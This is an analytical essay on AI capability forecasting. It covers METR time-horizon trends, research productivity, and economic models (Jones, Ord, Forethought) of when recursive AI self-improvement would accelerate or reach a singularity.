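On November 20, 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the additions include tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour.

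This is strong evidence against a plateau in 2026, at least for such tasks. It is also evidence against the two-part model, which predicted that growth would flatten soon after July. Four months is a short test, and the comparison is inexact because the tasks changed, but a doubling time of 3.6 months is about half the seven months that METR first reported.

It is harder to say whether growth sped up or slowed during 2026. In January, METR estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Its November estimate, about 110 days, falls between them. The time horizons of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February and 27 hours in November are weak evidence of a sharp slowdown, even though they imply a doubling time of about eight months. They were measured on different tasks, and the true February figure could have been anywhere from 5 to 66 hours.

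Cotra's forecasts show how easy it is to overreact to one of these measurements. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of the year was a 24-hour horizon. After the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that this forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, which is close to the original forecast, though it was measured on harder tasks.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. METR estimates how long people take to complete each task by averaging only the successful attempts, and it treats the result as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in these times. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would move them by a factor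 of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. If every horizon is off by the same factor, the ratios between them stay the same, and so does the growth rate.

An error that grows with task length would be more serious. For example, METR may have assigned stronger engineers to the harder tasks. If they finished faster than typical engineers would have, METR has underestimated the length of the long tasks, and true growth has been faster than it reports. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

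### How the choice of scale changes the shape

The same progress can look exponential on one scale and linear on its logarithm, as the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in August 2026. A horizon that starts at one hour and doubles every 3.6 months goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 hours, while the number of doublings goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, which is a straight line. METR's chart and ECI can therefore give very different impressions of similar progress. METR's regression treats ability as the logarithm of the horizon, log₂ h, because a model's chance of success on a given task depends on that logarithm.

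Whether a curve has an inflection point also depends on the scale, because the logarithm of a logistic curve doesn't have one. A ceiling appears on both scales, so a time horizon that stops rising at 200 minutes also stops rising on a logarithmic plot. Evidence that a new model has passed a proposed ceiling is therefore more conclusive than an argument about where a curve bends.

Each doubling of the horizon may not be an equal step. METR's regression assumes that a task's difficulty for AI models rises by the same amount whenever the time humans take doubles. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks actually was for 26 AI models, and replaced this assumption with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes but rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI model than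 going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Between early 2023 and late 2024, record-setting models crossed a range where horizons double with little gain in ability, so the growth in horizons over those years overstates how much ability improved. This doesn't account for the later acceleration, because since early 2025 the longest horizons have been above 30 minutes, where each doubling has required a real gain in ability, and they have doubled faster than before. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They point out that METR estimates each model's horizon without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the trend to be exponential.

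Ord also argued that a time horizon could become infinite while other abilities lag. In the formula h = 2^(α/β), the horizon h grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided α is positive. A model that solves 60 percent of one-minute tasks has an α of about 0.4. If β is 0.1, its horizon is 2⁴, or 16, minutes. If training improves the model's performance on long tasks and β falls to 0.05, the horizon is 2⁸ minutes, or more than four hours. At a β of 0.02, it is 2²⁰ minutes, or about two years.

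When β reaches zero, task length no longer affects the model's success rate. The model succeeds on 60 percent of tasks of any length, so its 50 percent time horizon is infinite, even though it still fails 40 percent of one-minute tasks. Real models do far better on short tasks than this hypothetical one, but the same arithmetic applies to them. A time horizon could rise superexponentially, and even reach infinity at a finite date, without any sudden leap in what the model can do.

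### Work that is hard to score

METR's older tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic scorer. A two-hour task is one that a new hire who doesn't know the project could finish in two hours, though an experienced team member might need far less time. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on the automatic scorer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) argues from AI companies' internal data that horizons on real research work are dozens of times shorter.

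METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but with horizons of very different lengths, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model with a 27-hour horizon in software may therefore have a much shorter or longer one in, say, negotiating a contract.

Progress may be fastest in code and mathematics partly because a computer can check the answers. Reinforcement learning needs a quick, reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded. Tests can provide this for a program, but a new research direction may take years to evaluate, and experts may disagree about it even then. Epoch AI gives the same reason for doubting that the acceleration it measured extends to tasks that are harder to check.

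METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's researchers, who scored the designs, considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These low scores don't establish a plateau, which would show up only in repeated measurements over time. In an early sign of progress, Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

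## Why might a technology that produces intelligence be different?

The performance of steam engines, propeller aircraft and vacuum tubes eventually leveled off, and people had to invent their successors. Some researchers expect AI to be different because it could do the inventing itself. Progress could then continue even if every method of building AI eventually saturates, as long as AI helps find the next one.

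### The argument and its two conclusions

The argument has six premises:

1. New technologies come from intelligent work, such as thinking of a solution to a problem and working out how to test it.
2. Earlier machines multiplied muscle or calculation, but people still did the inventing, and the number of inventors grew slowly.
3. AI can do an inventor's work, and companies can run many copies of it, so the supply of inventors can grow much faster than the human population.
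4. Some of these AI inventors can work on AI itself, which makes later ones more capable or cheaper to run.
5. Research effort then grows fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
6. The physical limits on AI are too distant to matter in practice.

People draw two conclusions from this. The weak conclusion is that AI shortens the gaps between S-curves, because it helps people find a better method sooner than they would alone. This requires only premises 1 to 3, plus the assumptions that a better method exists and that somebody will pay to develop it. For example, extra inventors might not have produced a successor to the SR-71, because few customers wanted one.

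The strong conclusion, that growth has no ceiling that matters, requires all six premises. If AI can't improve AI, the growth of research effort depends on how many chips companies buy and on what human researchers discover. If the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than research effort, AI keeps improving but each advance takes longer than the last. If only the last premise fails, progress could accelerate for years and then stop at a physical limit, which would look like one very steep S-curve.

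### From Good's machine to a method of invention

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing, argued in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could put a good enough machine to work designing an even better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design better machines than people can. Good called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

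Good's conclusion that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow requires a further assumption about the size of each improvement. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 percent better, which designs one 5 percent better than itself, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but the total improvement over the first machine never exceeds about 21 percent.

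In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) made this assumption the central question. He asked how much more capable an AI system would become by applying its abilities to improving itself, and compared this to a nuclear reactor. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, each neutron produced an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. If the average had been slightly below 1, the reaction would have died away.

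Yudkowsky expected AI to be well above the equivalent threshold. Farming, science and computers all made people more productive, but people could not use the gains to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could run on more hardware and rewrite its own software. Yudkowsky accepted that each discovery is a one-time gain, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", but saw no reason to expect such gains to stop at any particular point. Gains can stop for one measure of performance, as they did for airspeed, but this is weak evidence about technology as a whole.

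The economist Zvi Griliches called the technique behind hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to develop new varieties for one locality after another. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, argue that machine learning may be another such method, with unusually broad uses. Genetically engineered mice, by contrast, changed medical research but don't help engineers design aircraft. Optical lenses are a closer parallel to machine learning, because they were directly useful in spectacles and also led to microscopes and telescopes, which opened up new fields of science.

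But a method of invention still needs inventors. Hybridization made corn breeders more productive without adding to their number. Most of the tools Cockburn and colleagues had in mind were similar, such as neural networks that predict which molecules are worth testing as drugs. Premise 3 requires much more, because AI would also have to choose the problems and judge the results. By late 2026, AI had done some work at this level in mathematics but not in METR's test of designing AI evaluations, so the premise holds in some kinds of research but not yet in others.

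### The objection that tools have always built better tools

The writer Magnus Vinding argues in *When Machines Improve Machines* that machines improving machines would be less of a change than it sounds, because people have always used their best tools to build better ones. Steam engines, for example, helped produce better steam engines. Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam's example of Intel, which uses computers to design its chips. Faster chips can run more sophisticated design software, which helps Intel design still faster chips, yet Intel's growth slowed as the company got bigger.

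The essay *Research Progress in AI is Continuous and Slowly Diminishing* extends this to science in general. Almost every field builds some of its own research tools, such as microscopes and particle accelerators, yet the essay claims that every field has reached diminishing returns. It concludes that the chance of runaway self-improvement in AI is far below 0.01 percent.

That figure reflects far too much confidence, because in all these examples people still did an essential part of the work. Suppose tools do 90 percent of the work on a project instantly and people do the rest. The project can then go at most ten times as fast, however much the tools improve. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, another skeptical essay, uses similar arithmetic: automating half of AI research is like doubling the staff, and automating 90 percent is like having ten times as many people. Automating 99 percent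 would be like having a hundred times as many. If AI did all the thinking, human labor would no longer set a cap. The history of microscopes and chip-design software can't show what would happen then, because no field has had tools that could replace its researchers.

Vinding counters that even with a million times as many agents writing better software, other bottlenecks would soon appear, such as hardware and energy production. Removing them would require improvements across the whole economy, which Vinding regards as the real self-improving system.

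Yudkowsky offers a rough test of how much such bottlenecks matter. Most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that the researchers' thinking limits progress more than the equipment does. Astronomers and particle physicists, by contrast, schedule every minute on their telescopes and accelerators. AI developers run their chips day and night, so by this test computing power already limits AI research to some extent. Vinding is right that more thinking would not remove every bottleneck.

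Growth could still accelerate even if we treat the whole economy as the unit. AI could restart a version of Kremer's loop between population and ideas if companies spent their revenue on chips and used the chips to run more AI researchers. Vinding accepts that the world economy has sped up before, but recent trends in economic growth and hardware make him doubt that it will again.

The objection counts against the strong conclusion much more than the weak one, because a tool can speed up research without causing a runaway. Chip-design software, for example, lets engineers lay out billions of transistors, which they could not do by hand.

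### Ideas are getting harder to find

Faster research also has to contend with a well-documented decline in research productivity. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measured this productivity, defined as a technology's percentage growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If new ideas were always equally easy to find, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth.

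Their best-known case is Moore's law, which held from 1971 to 2014 while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8 percent a year. To measure effort, they added up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers and divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers. When they counted the industry's spending in other ways, they found that productivity fell by a factor of between 8 and 26.

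| Technology | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The crop figures cover only research on better seeds. Bloom and colleagues also found that research productivity fell by about 10 percent a year on average at the companies they studied, and declined at more than 85 percent of them.

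The row for the whole economy matters most for S-curves because it tests whether new technologies, such as electricity and the semiconductor, keep research as productive as ever overall even if research on each technology yields less and less. Bloom and colleagues compared total research effort with growth in total factor productivity. Since the 1930s, research effort had risen 23-fold, while productivity growth had slowed somewhat. New technologies kept arriving, but they didn't stop the decline in research productivity. The measure is crude, since it counts spending on films and music as research and leaves out research done abroad, but these errors would have to be enormous to explain a 41-fold fall.

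*Must-Read*, a commentary published by Equitable Growth, objects that steady exponential growth is an odd standard. After 25 doublings, a chip has about 32 million times as many transistors as at the start. The next doubling adds that many again, so it is hardly surprising that it takes about 25 times as many researchers as the first. Measured by transistors added, each researcher is now far more productive. This is a fair point about the word "harder", and Bloom and colleagues themselves say that a more accurate title for their paper might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But the argument about AI needs exponential growth, so the objection doesn't remove the problem.

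None of this is evidence of a ceiling. Chips kept improving exponentially for four decades while research productivity fell, because the industry kept hiring more researchers. But the US population grew only about two and a half times while the country's research effort grew 23-fold, so most of the increase came from devoting a larger share of the economy to research, and that share can't rise indefinitely. In *What if we could automate invention?*, Matt Clancy points to slowing population growth as a further drag on progress. AI could matter because it offers a new supply of researchers just as the human supply is running short.

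### Thorstad's case against sustained acceleration

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) challenges the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become many times more intelligent than people. The claim depends on rapid growth continuing through many rounds of improvement, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have not given nearly enough evidence for that. Population growth, for example, once accelerated and then slowed.

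Thorstad criticizes arguments by the philosophers David Chalmers and Nick Bostrom. Chalmers suggested that a more intelligent designer would produce a proportionally more intelligent machine. He cited Turing, who was only modestly more intelligent than an average person but designed a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. As Thorstad notes, this is a single example from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It can't show that gains would stay proportional after many rounds. Bostrom assumed that research effort stayed roughly constant while computer capacity doubled every 18 months, so that progress became easier as computers improved. The 18-fold rise in chip research contradicts the assumption of constant effort.

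Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times as intelligent. Chess programs gained a roughly constant number of rating points a year while their computing power grew exponentially. However, chess ratings are logarithmic, which weakens this example. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a fixed opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in points is an exponential rise in the odds. Whether intelligence grew slowly or quickly depends on which scale matters for research, which nobody has established.

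Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish go first. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI would not help, because the growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents". The difficulty does come from the problems, but the total catch also depends on how many people are fishing. If their number grows fast enough, they can catch more fish every year even as each fish takes longer to catch. Thorstad acknowledges that falling research productivity describes what a fixed amount of research yields, not how much research AI could supply.

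In their reply, *Rebooting the singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025) separate weak and strong versions of the singularity hypothesis and argue that the weak one is much easier to defend, though nearly as worrying for AI safety. They also model the conditions under which rapid growth could occur. Thorstad's criticisms work best against the view that an explosion is the default outcome. They don't show that an explosion is impossible, and Thorstad doesn't claim they do.

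### Whether research effort can outpace rising difficulty

Moore's law shows how falling research productivity and a growing workforce interact. If research effort per doubling rose 18-fold over about 21 doublings, each doubling took roughly 14 percent more work than the one before. Suppose 1,000 researchers need two years for the first doubling, and the work required keeps rising by 14 percent per doubling. The table shows how long the tenth doubling takes at different rates of workforce growth.

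| Growth in researchers with each doubling | Researchers during the tenth doubling | Time the tenth doubling takes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6.5 years |
| 14 percent | 3,250 | 2 years |
| 30 percent | 10,600 | 7 months |
| 100 percent | 512,000 | 5 days |

Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in every row, but progress slows in the first, stays exponential in the second and accelerates in the other two. In the last row, the workforce doubles whenever the technology does, which is roughly what premise 4 would mean if AI systems that were twice as good could do twice as much research. That row is not a forecast, since no chip company could build and test a new design in five days.

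MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that the number of human researchers grows by at most 4 percent a year, but they expect AI research effort to grow 25-fold a year. They get this figure by multiplying a tenfold yearly increase in the effective compute used for training by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in the computing power available to run models. They calculate that achieving a century of technological progress in a decade would require research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers duplicating one another's work.

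In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI has already matched human researchers, developers can no longer increase the computing power they use for training, and AI does not set off a feedback loop by improving its own software. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, enough to produce in one decade what would take more than three hundred years at the current rate of progress. If this is right, very fast progress requires AI that can replace human researchers and enough computing power to run it, but not a self-improvement loop. They don't think such growth could go on forever, and say that any software feedback loop must eventually plateau.

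The weakest assumption in this calculation is that 25 times as much effective compute will do 25 times as much useful research, which may not be true. The comparison also somewhat understates the progress of human researchers, who get better computers every year too. Still, the estimate has a wide margin for error, because research effort would only need to double each year, not grow 25-fold.

It is also unclear how much each extra AI researcher would add. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers could run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than the number of leading human researchers. In an online discussion of *Rebooting the singularity*, a reader objected that identical copies would share the same ideas and blind spots. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that keeps hiring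 people must accept less and less talented ones, but it could copy its best AI researcher as often as it liked, and the copies could learn different things. The reader accepted that a few copies would help, but thought a company made up entirely of copies would suffer from groupthink.

Adding researchers has diminishing returns even when they are all different, because they duplicate work and some discoveries have to come before others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up research only about 30-fold. Yudkowsky notes that Intel could have hired twice as many researchers but didn't expect that would produce new chips twice as fast. AIs doing research might get around part of this by thinking faster, but their experiments would still take time.

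Both sides can therefore accept that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI will add research effort faster than the difficulty rises, and for how long. Faster research would use up the easy ideas sooner, so a large one-time increase in researchers would bring a burst of progress but not lasting acceleration. Acceleration would last only if each advance in AI added enough research capacity to make the next one come sooner. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* suggests comparing the pace of improvement in AI with the growth in research spending. If AI keeps improving only because companies spend exponentially more on it, as they did on chips, that would be evidence against a runaway loop.

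## Under what conditions would self-improvement keep compounding?

Self-improvement would keep compounding if each advance in AI added research capacity faster than new ideas became harder to find. With fixed computing power, this happens when the returns to research, r, exceed 1. The standard model then predicts infinite capability at a finite date, but only because it assumes that improvements take effect instantly and that AI capability has no upper limit.

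### Jones's equation

In 1995 Charles Jones, the economist who criticized the simple version of Kremer's population model, published a model of technological progress that many recent papers on AI apply to self-improvement. Its central equation is

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The exponents λ and β describe two obstacles to faster progress.

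λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 2^0.6, or about 1.52, times as much, because some of them duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate that a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up research about 30-fold corresponds to a λ of about 0.74.

β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed number of researchers would produce steady exponential growth. If β is 0.4, every doubling of A multiplies the percentage growth rate by 2^(−0.4), or 0.76, so the same researchers improve the technology 24 percent more slowly after each doubling.

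More researchers can make up for this. If their number grows at a constant percentage rate, technology eventually grows λ/β times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.8, for example, technology eventually grows 3 percent a year if the number of researchers grows 4 percent a year. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), following Bloom and colleagues, defines the returns to research, r, as the ratio λ/β. It is roughly the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research.

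The 18-fold rise in chip research described earlier amounts to 4.2 doublings of effort. It produced about 21 doublings in the number of transistors on a chip, so r for chips was about 5. That is far above 1, even though research productivity was falling. Chip progress still didn't accelerate, because people did the research and their number grew slowly. A high r produces acceleration only if the technology itself can do the research.

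### When AI supplies the researchers

Forethought illustrates the threshold with a toy model in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. The number of researchers doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

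If the work instead rises by half with each doubling, from two papers to three to four and a half, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and infinitely many fit into eight months. Progress accelerates whenever each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before.

Jones's equation gives the same result. Suppose that AI can do everything a human AI researcher does, and let A be the efficiency of its software, so that doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers that a given set of chips can run. If C is the amount of computing power, then L = C × A. Putting this into Jones's equation and holding C fixed gives

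dA/dt ∝ A^(1 + λ − β)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). It rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, which is the same as r being greater than 1. It stays constant if r is 1 and falls if r is below 1. This is Kremer's loop with AI systems in place of people.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, derives the same equation but uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r equal 1 at the threshold but differ elsewhere. For example, Ord's r is 1.2 both when λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4 and when λ = 0.4 and β = 0.2, but the returns to research are 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second.

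Suppose λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, so λ − β = 0.2. When software efficiency doubles, so does the number of AI researchers, which speeds up research 1.52-fold. But ideas also become harder to find, which multiplies the growth rate by 0.76. The net effect is 1.52 × 0.76, or about 1.15, so each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before. If β is 0.8 instead, λ − β is −0.2, and each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before.

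The table shows how long it takes to reach a given number of doublings if the first one takes a year.

| Doublings | Total improvement | Years if λ − β = 0.2 (r = 1.5) | Years if λ − β = 0 (r = 1) | Years if λ − β = −0.2 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32-fold | 3.9 | 5 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 1,024-fold | 5.8 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 1 million-fold | 7.2 | 20 | 101 |
| 30 | 1 billion-fold | 7.6 | 30 | 424 |
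| Infinitely many | Infinite | 7.7 | Never | Never |

Ideas get harder to find in every column. Even when r is 1.5, each doubling takes 74 percent more researcher-years than the last, but twice as many researchers do the work, so each doubling finishes sooner than the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point that improvements can require more work and still arrive faster.

Growth speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1. Crowding, which lowers λ, weakens both effects. If r is 3, each doubling takes 63 percent as long as the last with no crowding (λ = 1), and 79 percent as long when λ is 0.5.

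*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the threshold as a stability boundary that depends on whether the extra research productivity from each improvement outweighs the rising difficulty of further improvements. This condition doesn't include how intelligent the AI is, so a mediocre AI researcher could exceed the threshold if easy improvements were plentiful, and even a brilliant one could fall short in a nearly exhausted field.

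Ord also points out that A in this equation measures how much research the chips can do, so the model describes an explosion of labor rather than intelligence. Forethought tries to include both by counting an improvement in ability as a doubling if it helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. This makes the units consistent but assumes that extra copies and extra ability are interchangeable.

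### Slower growth without a ceiling

When r is below 1, AI still has no ceiling in this model. In the right-hand column of the table, software efficiency follows

A = (1 + 0.149t)^5

where t is in years. Between years 10 and 11, A rises from 95 to 127, a gain of 32 units or 34 percent. Between years 20 and 21 it rises from 991 to 1,191, a gain of 200 units or 20 percent. The percentage growth rate falls toward zero, but the absolute gains keep getting larger. A graph of A curves upward forever and has no inflection point, so it isn't an S-curve at all.

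Ord notes that this is a property of the equation. Its diminishing returns have the same strength at every level of technology, so they can slow growth but never stop it. For AI to saturate, returns have to get worse as the technology improves. Forethought expects this to happen eventually, with r falling to 0 at the physical limit, where more research brings no further progress. A measured r of 0.75 would be evidence that growth will slow, but it would provide almost no information about the ceiling.

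Progress could also be very fast for a while with r below 1. In one of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7, there is no crowding, and software efficiency first doubles a month after AI takes over all the research. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Efficiency therefore rises about 30-fold in ten months, even though each doubling is slower than the last.

These results also assume that computing power stays constant. If it keeps growing, a loop with r below 1, which is too weak to run away on fixed hardware, amplifies that growth and could still speed up AI progress a great deal. Software efficiency eventually grows r/(1 − r) times as fast as computing power. With r = 0.75, this multiplier is 3, so if computing power doubled every year, software efficiency would double three times a year. Growth would stay exponential for as long as companies kept adding chips at that pace.

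### When AI does only part of the research

The basic model assumes that AI can do the whole job and that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that treating researchers as interchangeable lets quantity substitute for quality. Under Jones's equation, enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

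Tadepalli's model divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. When A rises by 1 percent, each unit of computing power does η percent more research on the automated tasks (efficiency), and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ percent (capability). Each kind of improvement has its own returns:

efficiency returns = λη/β

capability returns = λμ/((1 − σ)β)

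Here σ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for a shortage of work on another. Progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. If the lower return is exactly 1, growth settles at a constant percentage rate, and if it is below 1, growth is slower than exponential.

Very high returns of one kind can't make up for low returns of the other. If AI gets cheaper to run but can't take on new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the overall speed. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the tenfold cap on speed described earlier applies only if σ is 0, meaning no task can substitute for another. With the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, the cap is about 370-fold. Running more copies of the AI raises neither cap. If AI takes on new tasks without getting more efficient, the same chips are spread over more tasks, so each task gets less computing power.

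AI research therefore doesn't need to be fully automated for progress to keep accelerating, but the human share has to keep shrinking fast enough. This part of the model needs the most caution, because it assumes μ stays the same however small the human share becomes. If people always had to do even 1 percent of the tasks, total research effort would eventually stop growing, and progress would slow down again. The model covers whether AI can replace human thinking but leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and for training new models, so its conditions might hold while hardware still limits progress.

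*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calculates that acceleration sustains itself if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which outsiders can track, raises research productivity by more than 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research more than 15 percent more productive. The paper's rough calculation suggests that the current effect is smaller.

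### Loops that take time

In Jones's equation, every improvement starts to help with research the moment someone finds it. In practice, developers have to train a new model or build a new chip first. This delay determines whether growth can ever reach infinity in a finite time.

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes such a loop in computer hardware. The cost of computing was halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that this rate was proportional to the number of computer scientists. Once AI had doubled that number, costs would halve every two years, which would make still more AI affordable. If each year's spending was enough to buy, at starting prices, AI equal to the entire human field, his equations reached infinity in under five years. With a hundredth of that spending, they reached it in a little over 21 years.

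Solomonoff didn't expect a literal infinity, and wrote that infinities in science usually mark the point where the equations break down. He also saw that his assumption depended on a succession of technologies, like the one Kurzweil later described. He wrote that for successors nobody had discovered yet, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

Ord uses a simpler version in which AI does all the research. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is

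2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

This leaves out the rising difficulty of chip research, but including it changes little. If each doubling takes 14 percent more work than the last, as it did for chips, the total is about 4.7 years.

Waiting for each improvement delays the singularity. *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999) models computers that do research at a rate proportional to their speed, with every gain taking effect at once. If computing speed would otherwise double every two years, it reaches infinity in this model after about 2.9 years, instead of the four it takes when research has to wait for each improvement.

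A bigger problem is that nobody can design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in an arbitrarily short time. Suppose no doubling can take less than three months.

| Year | Computing speed with no minimum | Computing speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 | Infinite | 32 |
| 5 | No value | 512 |
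| 6 | No value | 8,192 |

The two columns are identical until year 3.75. After that, the right-hand one grows 16-fold a year, compared with about 1.4-fold a year at the beginning. This is extremely fast but still ordinary exponential growth. Any minimum, even a single day, would remove the singularity, though growth with a one-day minimum would be far faster.

Ord uses "generation time", a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear reactions, to mean the time it takes to go around the loop once. In Fermi's reactor, each generation of neutrons was barely larger than the one before, but their number still doubled within minutes because a generation lasted only about a tenth of a second. The doubling time can therefore shrink either because each loop produces a larger gain or because it takes less time.

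AI can reach a singularity, where its capability becomes infinite in finite time, only if its self-improvement loops get shorter. Suppose instead that every loop takes one year and that the gains grow from 2-fold in the first year to 4-fold, 16-fold and 256-fold in the next three. The average doubling time falls from a year to six months, three months and six weeks, and after four years AI is 32,768 times as good as at the start. This growth is superexponential, but it never reaches infinity, because AI completes only a finite number of loops by any given date and each loop brings a finite gain.

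Ord proves that growth in such a model is singular if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The loops shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve infinitely many steps.
- The gains from all the loops add up to more than any fixed amount. Ord calls this the boundlessness condition.

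Loops meet the Zeno condition if each takes half as long as the last, because infinitely many then fit into twice the length of the first. Loops that get shorter more slowly may not meet it. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their length approaches zero, but the total time grows without limit. The first thousand take about 7.5 years, and the first million take about 14.

The boundlessness condition allows gains to stay the same or even shrink, as long as they don't shrink too fast. The machines described earlier fail it because each gain was half the one before. Faster loops can't make up for gains that run out, nor can larger gains make up for loops that shorten too slowly.

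Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades, and improving how a model is trained takes months. An AI model can redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but these tools are only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so these gains would probably run out quickly unless the model itself also improved.

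Forethought considered a way to shorten the training loop. If researchers made training 30 times as efficient, they could finish a run in a third of the time and still train a model with ten times as much effective compute. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90 percent as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. However, efficiency gains that go into faster training can't also go into better models, so progress accelerates less than it would if training were instant. Forethought doesn't expect runs to keep getting shorter forever, so this loop would eventually reach a minimum time too.

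Ord's argument against a literal singularity is convincing, but it is much weaker as reassurance, because a loop with a short minimum time could still transform AI within a few years. Ord similarly points out that if AI simply made research ten times as fast, the world would get a decade of progress every year without any change in the shape of the curve.

### Adding a ceiling

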